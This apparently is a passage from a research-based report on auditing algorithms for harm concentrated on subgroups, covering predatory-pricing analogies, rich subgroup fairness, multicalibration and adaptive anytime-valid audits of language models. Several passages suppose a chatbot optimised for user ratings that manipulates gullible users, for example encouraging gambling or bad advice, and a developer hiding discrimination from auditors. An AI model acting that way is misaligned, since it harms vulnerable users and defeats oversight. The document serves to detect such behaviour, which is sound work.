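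Cheng and Nowag (2023) make a similar argument in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* and conclude that courts may need to change or even drop the recoupment requirement. Their main example is an Uber program called Hell, which targeted drivers rather than passengers. Uber collected data on which drivers were available through a competitor's app and matched it with its own records to find people who drove for both companies. It then sent those drivers more rides and offered them special bonuses, without telling them why. To keep these drivers, a competitor that could not identify them would have had to raise pay for all its drivers.

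Hell shows that a firm can find and reward the people a competitor depends on. It doesn't show that Uber paid more than the rides were worth, which would be the equivalent of selling below cost.

There is less evidence on prices set for individual shoppers. Cheng and Nowag mention that Amazon once varied prices according to browsing history, that hotel booking sites use demographic data, and that Home Depot has reportedly charged customers different prices. These examples show that such pricing exists, but not how common it is, and none involves a below-cost price aimed at a rival's customers. Cheng and Nowag concede that readers may find their argument speculative, and that it is unclear whether algorithms can target customers this precisely or soon will. They want the law to prepare for that possibility because it has usually reacted too late to new technology.

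Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, simulated three competing firms to test whether algorithms can learn predation without being told to exclude anyone. They used reinforcement learning to train the firms to set prices over four rounds. A firm that charged less than the average gained customers in the next round, and a firm whose demand fell too low had to leave the market. Two firms had a unit cost of 0.8, and the researchers varied the third's between 0.42 and 0.95.

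When the third firm's cost was 0.51, it learned to start by charging little more than cost. One rival was gone by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. With a still lower cost, the third firm drove out both rivals. When the three had similar costs, all survived, and when the third firm's cost was much higher, its rivals drove it out. Two different learning algorithms produced the same pattern, and in each case no firm could have gained much by changing its strategy alone.

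So learning algorithms can discover that it pays to sacrifice profit until a rival leaves. But the simulation provides little evidence about targeted predation, because each firm charged all its customers the same price. The rules also prohibited prices below cost, so all these strategies would have passed a price-cost test, even one limited to the contested sales. The firm that left had higher costs than at least one survivor, so the as-efficient-competitor test would treat its exit as ordinary competition. In some runs, consumers and firms taken together were better off than in a benchmark without exits, because early prices were low and an inefficient firm had left.

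### Discounts that only look predatory

Most targeted discounts are probably not attempts to exclude anyone. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that street vendors, the world's largest companies, and many firms without market power all offer bundled discounts.

A firm may also compete harder if it can limit a discount to the customers it is about to lose. In the example above, suppose the rival charges $70. The firm could offer the 50 contested customers $65 and earn $250 a month from them. If the law required one price for everyone, the firm would have to give up $14,250 on its loyal customers to gain that $250. It would not cut its price, and the 50 customers would pay the rival $70.

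This is a good argument against banning targeted discounts, but not against testing them separately. The $65 offer covers the $60 cost, so it passes even when an auditor looks at just those 50 customers. Offers that are temporarily below cost are harder to judge. If a new customer pays $30 for the first month and $80 for each of the next 11, a test of the first month finds a $30 loss. Over the year, the customer pays about $76 a month on average, so the firm makes a profit. A narrow test can therefore go wrong by covering too short a period. The European Commission says the right period depends partly on how often the firm sets its prices.

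Another worry is that firms cannot predict which sales an authority will test. In *Competing Too Well*, Abbott (2026) complains that the new guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful.

### Choosing the comparison set in an AI audit

An AI auditor can apply the same principle by testing the cases where harm would earn the system the most reward, which are the equivalent of the contested sales. For a chatbot trained on user ratings, these are conversations where the user would rate a harmful response above a harmless one. For Facebook's ad system, they include people who have just clicked on a scam ad. The auditor would report the harm rate for these cases separately, so that good behavior elsewhere could not offset it.

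The developer of a language model can find such cases more directly than a competition authority can. The Commission could not observe which chips Intel's customers would have chosen without the rebates, but a developer can generate a harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt and compare their reward model scores. The prompts for which the harmful response scores higher form the comparison set. This selects cases by incentive rather than by how the system behaved, so it doesn't guarantee a bad result. The reward model must receive the same information about the user as the chatbot does. Without the notes about Mateo's trust in the chatbot, it could not predict that he would welcome bad advice.

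The *Qualcomm* judgment also suggests that auditors should not ignore a group just because it is small, which New York's rules for hiring tools allow them to do. The Commission could base a whole case on what Qualcomm said was 0.7% of the market. However, it had Qualcomm's sales records and did not need to estimate a rate from a few people.

Other parts of the analogy fail. A predatory price loses money on the contested sales, at least for a while, and a price-cost test detects that loss. A chatbot that flatters susceptible users gets higher ratings from them immediately. Its developer's records would show unusually satisfied users and no loss, so the auditor has to measure the harm directly.

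Courts tolerate some undetected predatory pricing because customers who get the low price are better off for now. A user whom a chatbot encourages to gamble gets no such benefit, so auditors have less reason to clear the system when the evidence is uncertain. False alarms still do harm, because a developer who fears them may train the model to refuse reasonable requests or lecture people who wanted sympathy.

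The biggest difference is that chatbot audits often have no agreed equivalent of cost. Economists argue about how to measure cost, but they agree that a sale that brings in less than it adds to costs needs an explanation. There is no comparable threshold for how much a chatbot may agree with a user's political views or encourage a risky plan. An auditor could compare the model's responses to one group with its responses to other users, but that would miss harm done to everyone equally. Comparing the model with the version before training on user ratings would show what the training changed, but the earlier version may also have been too harsh or too lenient. For clear-cut harms, such as recommending methamphetamine or inventing a booking, the auditor can count cases. For the rest, someone has to decide what an acceptable response is before the auditor can judge the results of a separate test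 of the contested cases.

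## Auditing over a rich class of subgroups

A developer can find the cases where harm increases the reward by comparing reward scores. An outside auditor usually can't see those scores and may not know which group to worry about. The auditor can instead define a very large family of subgroups in advance and search all of it for the group that the system treats most differently from everyone else.

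### Fair by race and fair by gender

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) shows why the family of subgroups has to be large. In its example, a population divides evenly into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier (a program that sorts people into two categories) accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
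|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, or Black people with white people, finds no difference. The differences appear only between combinations of race and gender, where they are as large as possible. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering* and point out that it can arise without anyone intending it.

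Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) give a legal example, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*. Five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. The evidence showed no discrimination against women as a whole, and the court would not let the five sue specifically as Black women. The judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. If an auditor records ten yes-or-no attributes, the definition of a group can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion.

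### A limit for every subgroup

The *subgroup class* is the set of all subgroups that an audit is meant to cover. A simple rule defines each subgroup. The rule may be a conjunction, such as "female, over 60 and self-employed", or a linear threshold rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and includes everyone whose total is above some threshold. Because the weights can take any value, a class of threshold rules can contain infinitely many groups.

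Kearns and colleagues set one limit, $\gamma$, for the whole class. Written for harm rates, the requirement is that every subgroup $g$ satisfies

$$p_g\,|h_g - H| \le \gamma,$$

where $p_g$ is the subgroup's prevalence, $h_g$ its harm rate and $H$ the overall harm rate. The researchers apply it to acceptance rates and to false positive rates. A false positive rate is the share of people without some outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, whom the system wrongly predicts will have it.

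Multiplying a subgroup's disparity by its prevalence lets a system pass the audit while treating a small group very differently. Suppose a system harms everyone in a 2% subgroup and nobody else. The overall harm rate is 2%, the subgroup's rate is 98 percentage points higher, and the product is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The system passes at $\gamma$ = 0.02 because the product is below that threshold.

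| Prevalence of the subgroup | Largest deviation allowed if $\gamma$ = 0.02 | If $\gamma$ = 0.005 | If $\gamma$ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| 2% | Any | 25 points | 5 points |
| 0.1% | Any | Any | Any |

The weighting is needed because an auditor who has sampled only five members of a group knows very little about its harm rate. The product can also be written as $|p_gh_g - p_gH|$, where $p_gh_g$ is the share of *all* cases that are both harmful and in the group. A random sample of 10,000 cases estimates any one such share to within about a percentage point, however small the group is. Estimating the shares for all groups at once requires more cases. The number depends on how flexible the class is, measured by its *VC dimension*, and not directly on how many groups it contains. For threshold rules over 18 features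 the VC dimension is only 19, so an audit can be feasible even when the class is infinite.

For rare harms, however, the rule adds little to an ordinary average. Since $p_gh_g$ can't exceed the overall harm rate $H$, the rule's product can't either. A chatbot that does harm in 0.1% of cases therefore passes at $\gamma$ = 0.02 for every subgroup, including one that it harms every time. The rule suits decisions such as hiring and lending, where the rates are far from zero. An auditor who uses it for rare harms has to set $\gamma$ well below $H$ and collect enough data to measure products that small.

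The rule also misses harm done to everyone equally, so the auditor needs a separate limit on the overall rate.

### Finding a harmed group by predicting decisions

Checking 3.5 billion groups one at a time takes too long. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a familiar machine learning problem, predicting the system's decisions from people's features.

To see why, suppose the system accepts half of all applicants. Any subgroup defines a crude rule that predicts "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. Let $p$ be the subgroup's share of applicants and $a$ its acceptance rate.

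1. The guess is right for the members whom the system accepts, who make up $pa$ of all applicants.
2. The system rejects half of all applicants, and $p(1-a)$ of these are members. The guess is right for the remaining $\tfrac12 - p(1-a)$.
3. Adding the two gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12 + 2p\left(a - \tfrac12\right)$.

The accuracy therefore differs from 50% by exactly twice the weighted deviation $p\,|a - \tfrac12|$. Black women in the example have a prevalence of 25% and an acceptance rate of zero, so guessing that the system accepts only them is right 25% of the time, and guessing that it rejects only them is right 75% of the time. The group with the largest weighted deviation is thus the one whose membership rule, or its opposite, best predicts the system's decisions. Hsu and colleagues show that when the overall acceptance rate isn't 50%, an equally exact relation holds among groups of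 the same size.

Computer scientists call this prediction problem *weak agnostic learning*. "Agnostic" means that the problem doesn't assume any rule in the class predicts perfectly. "Weak" means that if some rule in the class does clearly better than guessing, the algorithm only has to find one that beats guessing, possibly by a smaller margin. The proof works in both directions, so an efficient algorithm for either auditing or weak agnostic learning gives one for the other.

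Because weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes, including conjunctions and threshold rules, auditing those classes is hard too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can reliably find the mistreated group in a reasonable time. The obstacle is the amount of computation, so even an auditor with a complete record of every decision could be unable to find the group.

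The other consequence is more encouraging, because logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks often work in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence holds for each population separately, so if an ordinary method can predict a particular system's decisions, it can also audit that system. An optimizer that targets a group has to learn who belongs to it, so an auditor with the same features, similar methods and a comparable amount of data has a reasonable chance of finding the group too.

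If such an audit finds a mistreated group, anyone can check the finding by measuring that group's rate on new cases. A search that finds no such group is less conclusive, because the method may have missed one.

### When a clean result can be a guarantee

Hsu and colleagues looked for conditions under which an audit that finds no large deviation would prove that none exists. They assumed that people's features follow bell curves, as height roughly does. Under that assumption, they gave an efficient algorithm for threshold rules whose boundary passes through the population average, which comes within any chosen margin of the largest weighted deviation. An auditor can also test whether the data are regular enough for such methods to work, so a clean result could serve as a certificate.

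This is an advance, but it doesn't help with auditing small groups. When features follow a bell curve, every group the algorithm covers contains half the population, because any boundary through the average splits people evenly.

Hsu and colleagues proved that auditing over threshold rules with any boundary stays hard even when the features follow a bell curve, provided that a well-known cryptographic problem is hard. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether a mistreated group exists, let alone find it. Their proof uses decisions that alternate between acceptance and rejection in narrow stripes along a secret direction, with some random noise. Someone who knows the direction can see the stripes, but the decisions look random to everyone else.

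Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, because it would first have to find the direction. A developer who wanted to hide discrimination could build the pattern in, but the weighted deviation hidden this way is small and shrinks as the number of features grows.

### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also used the search for mistreated groups to train fairer classifiers. They set up a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. Each round has three steps:

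1. The learner trains a classifier that minimizes its errors plus penalties for unequal treatment of the groups that the auditor has found so far.
2. The auditor looks at the average of all the learner's classifiers and finds the group with the largest weighted deviation.
3. If that deviation is above $\gamma$, the group adds to the learner's penalties in the next round.

The method produces a mixture that picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision. If both algorithms always found their best moves, the game would approach the most accurate mixture that meets the limit. In the experiments both used linear regression, which isn't guaranteed to find those moves. The researchers also capped the total penalty at 10. With that cap, the theory guarantees only that the deviation will exceed $\gamma$ by at most about 0.1. That is roughly four times the largest deviation they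 found in a classifier trained for accuracy alone, so the case for the method rests on its measured results.

The main experiment used data on 1,994 American communities. The classifier predicted which communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The auditor compared false positive rates across all threshold rules over 18 attributes, most of them about race. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, extended the work to data on law students, school pupils and adults' incomes. For the communities, the two papers together give this range of choices:

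| Classifier | Share of communities misclassified | Largest weighted deviation found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy alone | About 12% | About 0.026 |
| Intermediate choice | 16% | Below 0.005 |
| Strictest limit | About 21% | About 0 |
| Predicts low crime everywhere | 30% | 0 |

A weighted deviation of 0.026 could be a gap of 26 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population. In the intermediate version, the gap for a group of that size is less than 5 points. Whether the smaller gap justifies four more errors per 100 communities depends on what the predictions are for. Kearns and colleagues leave that choice to the people affected and to experts in the field.

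Fairness gerrymandering also turned up in real data without anyone designing it. The researchers trained classifiers to equalize false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. In three of the four data sets, these classifiers were much less fair to subgroups than the ones from the game. In the fourth, which covered law students, equalizing one attribute at a time was nearly enough. The income data had only three protected attributes and still showed a large gap, so the small number of attributes in the law student data, four, doesn't seem to explain the difference.

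The auditor in these experiments could miss the worst group, so the researchers checked it against an exhaustive search over 400 pairs of weights in a simpler version with two attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. At the start, 61% of the groups defined by these weights had a weighted deviation above 0.02. By round 1,301, none was above 0.0028. The check covered fewer than 400 distinct groups, because some pairs define the same group (doubling both weights, for example, changes nothing). It is still good evidence that regression can find the worst group with two attributes, but it can't show that regression can do so with 18 attributes.

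On the income data, the method was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The researchers also measured both accuracy and fairness on the training data. A weighted deviation of 0.005 amounts to about ten of the 1,994 communities, so the results might differ in a new sample. La Cava and Moore (2020), in *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, later used the same auditor on predictions for cases held out from training. They found that random search was a strong competitor at trading accuracy against subgroup fairness.

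### Accurate predictions for every subgroup

Equal rates are not always a good goal, because a model that predicts low crime everywhere treats all groups alike but is useless. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes that predictions be accurate within every subgroup in the class.

One example is a lender whose algorithm predicts who will repay a mortgage. Members of one community are less likely to repay on average. The algorithm gives them all the same low score and distinguishes among other applicants instead, because that is more profitable. The score may be correct on average for the community, but it keeps members who would have repaid from getting a mortgage.

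Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, state two versions of the requirement side by side. Let $y(x)$ be the true probability for person $x$, $f(x)$ the prediction, and $g(x)$ equal to 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for others. *Multiaccuracy* requires that for every subgroup in the class,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(y(x) - f(x))\big]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

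This means that errors in the two directions roughly cancel within each subgroup. *Multicalibration* requires the same thing separately at each level of the prediction. Among members of a subgroup who receive a prediction of 30%, about 30% must actually have the outcome. Two lenders that each score one group of applicants show the difference:

| True chance of repaying | Predicted chance | Correct on average? | Correct at each level? |
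|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 100% for half, 0% for the rest | Yes | No |
| 100% for half, 0% for the rest | 50% for everyone | Yes | Yes |

The first lender arbitrarily divides a group of identical people, which only multicalibration forbids. The second lender ignores a large real difference within the group but still satisfies both requirements for the group as a whole. Both requirements forbid this only if the class also includes the reliable half as a subgroup, because the predictions for that half are 50 points too low.

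Multiaccuracy in this form has the same weakness as the limit $\gamma$, because errors of 50 points for a 2% subgroup add only 0.01 to the average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error relative to the subgroup's size and protecting only subgroups above a minimum size. They also measure it relative to the number of people at each prediction level, since errors could otherwise go undetected if a predictor used many levels with only a few people at each. Their definition still allows arbitrary errors for a small fraction of every subgroup.

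The algorithm that produces such predictions is simple:

1. Start with any predictions, such as 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a subgroup and a prediction level where the actual rate differs noticeably from the prediction.
3. Move those predictions to the actual rate.
4. Repeat until no such subgroup remains.

Because subgroups overlap, correcting the predictions for one can make them less accurate for another. The process still ends, because every correction lowers the average squared error of the predictions. If each correction changes the predictions for at least 2% of all cases by at least 10 percentage points, it lowers that error by at least 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002. If the initial prediction is 50% for everyone, the error starts at 0.25, so there can be at most 1,250 corrections.

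The second step is the hard one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that learning multicalibrated predictions is also equivalent to weak agnostic learning, so the same worst-case limits apply.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, unlike a requirement of equal error rates. For example, Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic disorders would have to distort its predictions to give both populations the same rate of false alarms. Multicalibration instead requires the company to predict accurately within each population, even if the Ashkenazi population then has more false alarms.

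An auditor can apply the weaker requirement to a finished system from outside. The method in *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) needs only the system's predictions and a fairly small set of cases with known outcomes. It trains a simple model to predict the system's errors from people's features. If that model succeeds, it has found a group for which the system is systematically wrong, and the method adjusts the predictions for that group and repeats the search. It also searches separately among the people for whom the system predicted "yes" and those for whom it predicted "no", which helps it avoid making good predictions worse.

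Kim and colleagues designed the method to work even when a developer had deliberately made a system fail one group while looking accurate overall. They tested it on image recognition, income prediction and a partly simulated medical task. It improved accuracy for minority groups without labels for race or gender, because other features in the data were correlated with them.

### Accurate prediction is not harmless treatment

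None of these guarantees limits what a system does with its predictions. A lender with perfectly calibrated scores can still charge desperate borrowers extortionate rates. Better predictions can also make targeting more harmful. For example, a chatbot optimized to please users would make fewer mistakes about whom to manipulate if it had multicalibrated estimates of which users will welcome bad advice.

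Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents an algorithm from adding discrimination when it learns from data, but does nothing about unfairness already in the data. If members of a community earn less because of past discrimination, an accurate prediction that they are less likely to repay a loan will reproduce the effect. Someone who wants to correct for that history may have good reason to depart from accurate predictions.

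An audit of harm should predict the harm itself. The auditor collects cases that a judge has labeled harmful or harmless, and uses them to train a predictor of harm that is multicalibrated over the subgroup class. The average prediction for each subgroup then estimates that subgroup's harm rate. The accuracy of these estimates depends on whether the judge recognizes the harm and whether the labeled cases represent real use.

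### Recent uses, including language models

Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (2025) attributes this partly to the difficulty of deciding which groups to protect and partly to algorithms that could not handle large data sets or many groups. It presents a faster method and reports results for more than 120 models on one company's internal platform. Overall prediction error, measured by log loss, fell for 88.7% of the models, and average calibration error fell for 86.0%. These results support the claim that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. But both measures are averages over all cases, so they don't show how much the predictions improved for the group that had the worst ones.

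For language models, researchers mostly use calibration to estimate whether an answer is correct. Checking calibration across even a few obvious groups, such as languages, can be informative. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, are well calibrated only in English, while Aya, which was built to be multilingual, is overconfident in every language.

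Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found something very like fairness gerrymandering in such estimates. They started from a 2024 method by Detommaso and colleagues that calibrates confidence separately for each topic, and applied it to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. For one set of questions about computer security, the confidence scores looked excellent. Splitting the answers by a feature of the written reasoning showed that two large errors had canceled out:

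| Answers about computer security with confidence of 70–80% | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Judging from the figures, this set contains only about 87 answers, 53 of them in the last row, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. The broader results are similar. On four benchmarks, adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the average squared error by between 4.5% and 15.0%, compared with using topics alone. It also reduced the error of a predictor of unsafe responses.

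The method doesn't assume that the written reasoning is honest. A chatbot that justifies harmful advice as good for the user could still be detected if its reasoning for that advice differs from its usual reasoning in a feature the auditor records. But Fedorova and colleagues grouped responses by topic and reasoning, not by type of user. To detect a chatbot that targets gullible people, an auditor would also need groups based on what the chatbot knows about its users.

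They also show that adding groups does not always help. A new group can improve the predictions only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, and even then it may not. Representative labeled data can also be hard to obtain.

### Why no audit can cover every group

No imperfect system could pass an audit that demanded equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup. Suppose a system harms 1% of people purely at random. The people it harmed are themselves a subgroup, with a harm rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues compare such a demand to overfitting, the mistake of treating chance patterns in a sample as real ones.

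When a group of borrowers repays much more often than an algorithm predicted, the algorithm may have neglected them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by holding the algorithm responsible only for groups that someone could have picked out beforehand, using the available data and a reasonably simple rule, such as self-employed women over 60. A random list of a thousand names would not qualify.

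The harm an audit misses therefore depends on which rules count as simple. As an extreme and artificial example, suppose people have ten yes-or-no attributes, all combinations are equally common, and a system harms everyone who has an odd number of the attributes, which is half the population. An auditor who checks every conjunction will find almost nothing. Any group defined by nine or fewer attributes has a harm rate of exactly 50%. Groups defined by all ten have a rate of 0% or 100%, but each contains only about 0.1% of people, so the weighted deviation is at most 0.0005. An auditor who uses threshold rules does far better, because people with at least five of the ten attributes make up 62% of the population and have a harm rate of 60%, which gives a weighted deviation of about 0.06.

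Neither class is better in general, and an auditor could use both. A richer class lets an audit detect harm to more groups, but it requires more data and makes the search harder. It can also lead to requirements that nobody wants. If the class for a lending audit includes people with a long record of unpaid debts, equal acceptance rates would require the lender to ignore that record. Kearns and colleagues therefore define their groups only by protected attributes such as race and gender. There is less reason to restrict the groups this way in an audit of harm, since a history of debt doesn't justify lying to someone.

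The auditor also can't define groups by features they never see. Kearns and colleagues mention a credit-scoring company that buys consumer data that an auditor may not know exists. Suppose such hidden data identify 2% of people, and the company's system harms all of them and nobody else. If the hidden data are unrelated to anything visible, every group the auditor can define has a harm rate of 2%, and the system appears to treat all groups equally.

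Features correlated with membership in the hidden group help only partly. If 10% of people share some visible feature, and half of the hidden group is among them, the harm rate for people with that feature is 10%. The weighted deviation is 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008, so an auditor who sets $\gamma$ at 0.005 would notice it. The other half of the hidden group is spread among the remaining 90% of people, where the harm rate is 1.1%.

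## Searching for the worst-treated group in an AI system

An audit over a rich class of subgroups needs a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Conversations don't come with such a table, and almost anything a user writes might matter. An expert may also need several minutes to judge one response. Developers therefore often test an AI system on only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each new case based on the earlier results. For example, if a chatbot gives bad advice about debt, the tester tries more questions about debt.

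This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it invalidates ordinary statistical tests, which assume that the tester decided in advance which cases to sample and when to stop. A tester who recalculates a p-value after every case, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, will eventually reject a system that just meets the standard. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what a tester can validly conclude from such a search.

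### Two opposing hypotheses

Their method scores each response as acceptable or unacceptable. The auditor chooses a minimum prevalence $\epsilon$ and a threshold $q$ for the share of acceptable responses, then tests two claims:

- The *model's null hypothesis* is that the system meets the threshold in every subgroup with a prevalence of at least $\epsilon$. Rejecting it means that the system fails at least one such group.
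- The *auditor's null hypothesis* is that the auditor's own search will settle on failing subgroups within a budget of $m$ cases. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

At most one of the two can be true, so testing both doesn't add to the risk of a false conclusion.

"Every subgroup" includes groups that no simple rule describes, so the model's null hypothesis is very hard to satisfy. If a system always fails on the same inputs, those inputs form a subgroup of their own. With $\epsilon$ = 5% and $q$ = 85%, such a system violates the null once its overall failure rate exceeds 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. Rejecting the null therefore shows only that a badly served group exists. The actionable information for a developer is the description of the groups the auditor was sampling at the time.

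### Testing by betting

The auditor starts with $1 of play money. In each round, the auditor chooses a subgroup, bets that the system will fail on a random case from it, and then draws the case. The odds are fair if the system's success rate in that subgroup is exactly the threshold $q$, and they are against the auditor if the rate is higher. So if the system meets the threshold in every subgroup, the auditor can't expect to make money, whichever subgroups they choose.

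In the simplest version, the auditor names a lower success rate $r$ that they suspect. An acceptable response multiplies the money by $r/q$, and an unacceptable one multiplies it by $(1-r)/(1-q)$. If $q$ is 85% and $r$ is 60%, the two multipliers are 0.71 and 2.67. When the true success rate is 85%, the average multiplier is

$$0.85 \times \frac{0.60}{0.85} + 0.15 \times \frac{0.40}{0.15} = 1.$$

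The auditor rejects the null hypothesis for the model if the money reaches $20. Four failures in a row would bring it to $51. If the true success rate in the chosen groups is 60%, reaching $20 takes about 20 cases on average.

The $20 target comes from Ville's inequality, a theorem in probability. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how they bet or when they stop. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the auditor follows hunches, changes course after a surprising answer or extends the test after a losing streak. Statisticians call such a result *anytime-valid*.

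The auditor has to place each bet before seeing the result, and the case has to be a random draw from the chosen subgroup. The bet would not be fair if the auditor picked a question already known to fool the system.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the group, because once the auditor suspects the right one, this method can prove severe concentrated harm with few cases. Suppose the standard allows a 1% harm rate and the auditor suspects that the group's rate is 50%. A harmful response multiplies the auditor's money by 50, and a harmless one roughly halves it. A harmful response in either of the first two cases is enough to reject the system, whereas an auditor who relied on a low overall average would need thousands of cases.

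Zhou and colleagues add two refinements for auditors who are still searching. The first adjusts the suspected success rate $r$ as results come in. The second reserves some of the money for bets that start later, so an auditor who spends the first 30 cases learning where to look doesn't lose the whole stake.

### How much a pass is worth

An auditor can fail a system before the budget of $m$ cases runs out, but can't reliably pass one until then. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of a valid test of the auditor's null passing a deserving system any earlier is at most the test's permitted error rate, such as 5%, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something in the remaining cases.

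Once the budget is spent, the auditor bets the other way, so each acceptable response increases the auditor's money. With $q$ at 85% and a suspected success rate of 95%, the auditor needs 27 acceptable responses in a row to reach $20.

Whether a system passes an audit depends on how the auditor searches as well as on the system itself. An auditor who asks only about the weather will pass nearly any chatbot, even if the statistics are correct, because those questions would never reveal a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the search is guaranteed to converge on a failing subgroup whenever one exists, and only in the limit as the number of test cases grows. Some methods meet the first condition, such as random sampling combined with a model that learns to predict the scores. But finding a mistreated group can be as hard as learning to predict the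 system's decisions, so 40 or 400 cases may be far too few.

### From simulated faults to clinical notes

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated systems that answered 448 graduate-level science questions. Three were weak in chemistry, with success rates of 25–40%, 50–75% and 60–77% in that subject, and a fourth had no weak subject. The threshold was 85%, and the auditor could check up to 250 answers.

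An auditor who already knew about the chemistry problem could reject a faulty system after 15 to 25 answers. Among auditors who had to find the fault, the one that used both refinements succeeded most often. It used neural networks to predict from a question's text where the system would fail. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often passed faulty systems. No method reported a fault in the system that had none.

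However, the weak group, chemistry, was large, with 42% of the questions. The weakest system could not have answered more than 75% of all questions correctly, so an ordinary average would have shown the weakness.

The second experiment is closer to the problem of hidden groups. A language model had extracted facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold. Across 28 categories, however, agreement ranged from 58% to 100%, and it was below the threshold in 11. The adaptive auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it learned to sample them most. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84.

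The text the auditor received here defined the category, an advantage it would often lack with a chatbot. A search can't learn to concentrate on gullible users if nothing in its input distinguishes them from other users.

### Bounds on many groups at once

Some auditors already have a large random sample of judged cases and don't need to choose new ones. To allow for groups that look bad by chance, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate a margin of error that holds for all the groups together:

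1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every group's rate, and record the largest change from the original data after adjusting for group size.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and base the margin on the value that only 5% of the repetitions exceed.

In large samples, there is a 95% chance that every group's true rate satisfies its bound, so the auditor can look through the results first and then examine whichever group seems worst. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 cases to audit a prediction method that was right 90% of the time overall. They checked 1,275 overlapping ranges of a variable that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the method was right at least 80.2% of the time in every range of width 1.

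The audit limits the chance of wrongly certifying even one group as safe, because a false certificate could leave people unprotected. Wrongly flagging a group as badly treated mostly leads to some extra investigation, so the audit limits only the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%.

Cherian and Candès applied this method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Earlier work had shown that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. By searching combinations of race, sex and age, they found two patterns that an audit by race alone would have missed. Nearly every group of people under 25 was flagged for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, because a high-risk label was unusually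 unreliable for these groups.

Small groups still have wide margins. In the recommended version, halving a group's size widens its margin by about 41%, as in ordinary statistics, but only down to a minimum share of the data, such as 1%. Below that, each halving makes the margin four times as wide. More data helps the method certify more of the ranges that it should. In another simulation, it certified 15% of them with 100 cases and 74% with 1,600.

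### Letting software propose the groups

An auditor can also ask software to suggest which groups to check, a task that *BehaviorBox* (2025) calls *slice finding*.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires. It then groups similar skills into a tree, with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below, and looks for branches where the model being tested does significantly worse than a chosen standard. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of geometry questions that needed trigonometry. Training on data aimed at the weaknesses found this way improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as training on data aimed at mathematics in general.

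Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches they test, and suggest adjusting the standard of evidence instead. This approach is reasonable for choosing training data, where a false lead only wastes some effort, but it would be risky in an audit that accuses a developer of harming a group. The tree also sorts cases by what the user asked, so it might have no weak branch even if a chatbot gives gullible people bad advice on every topic.

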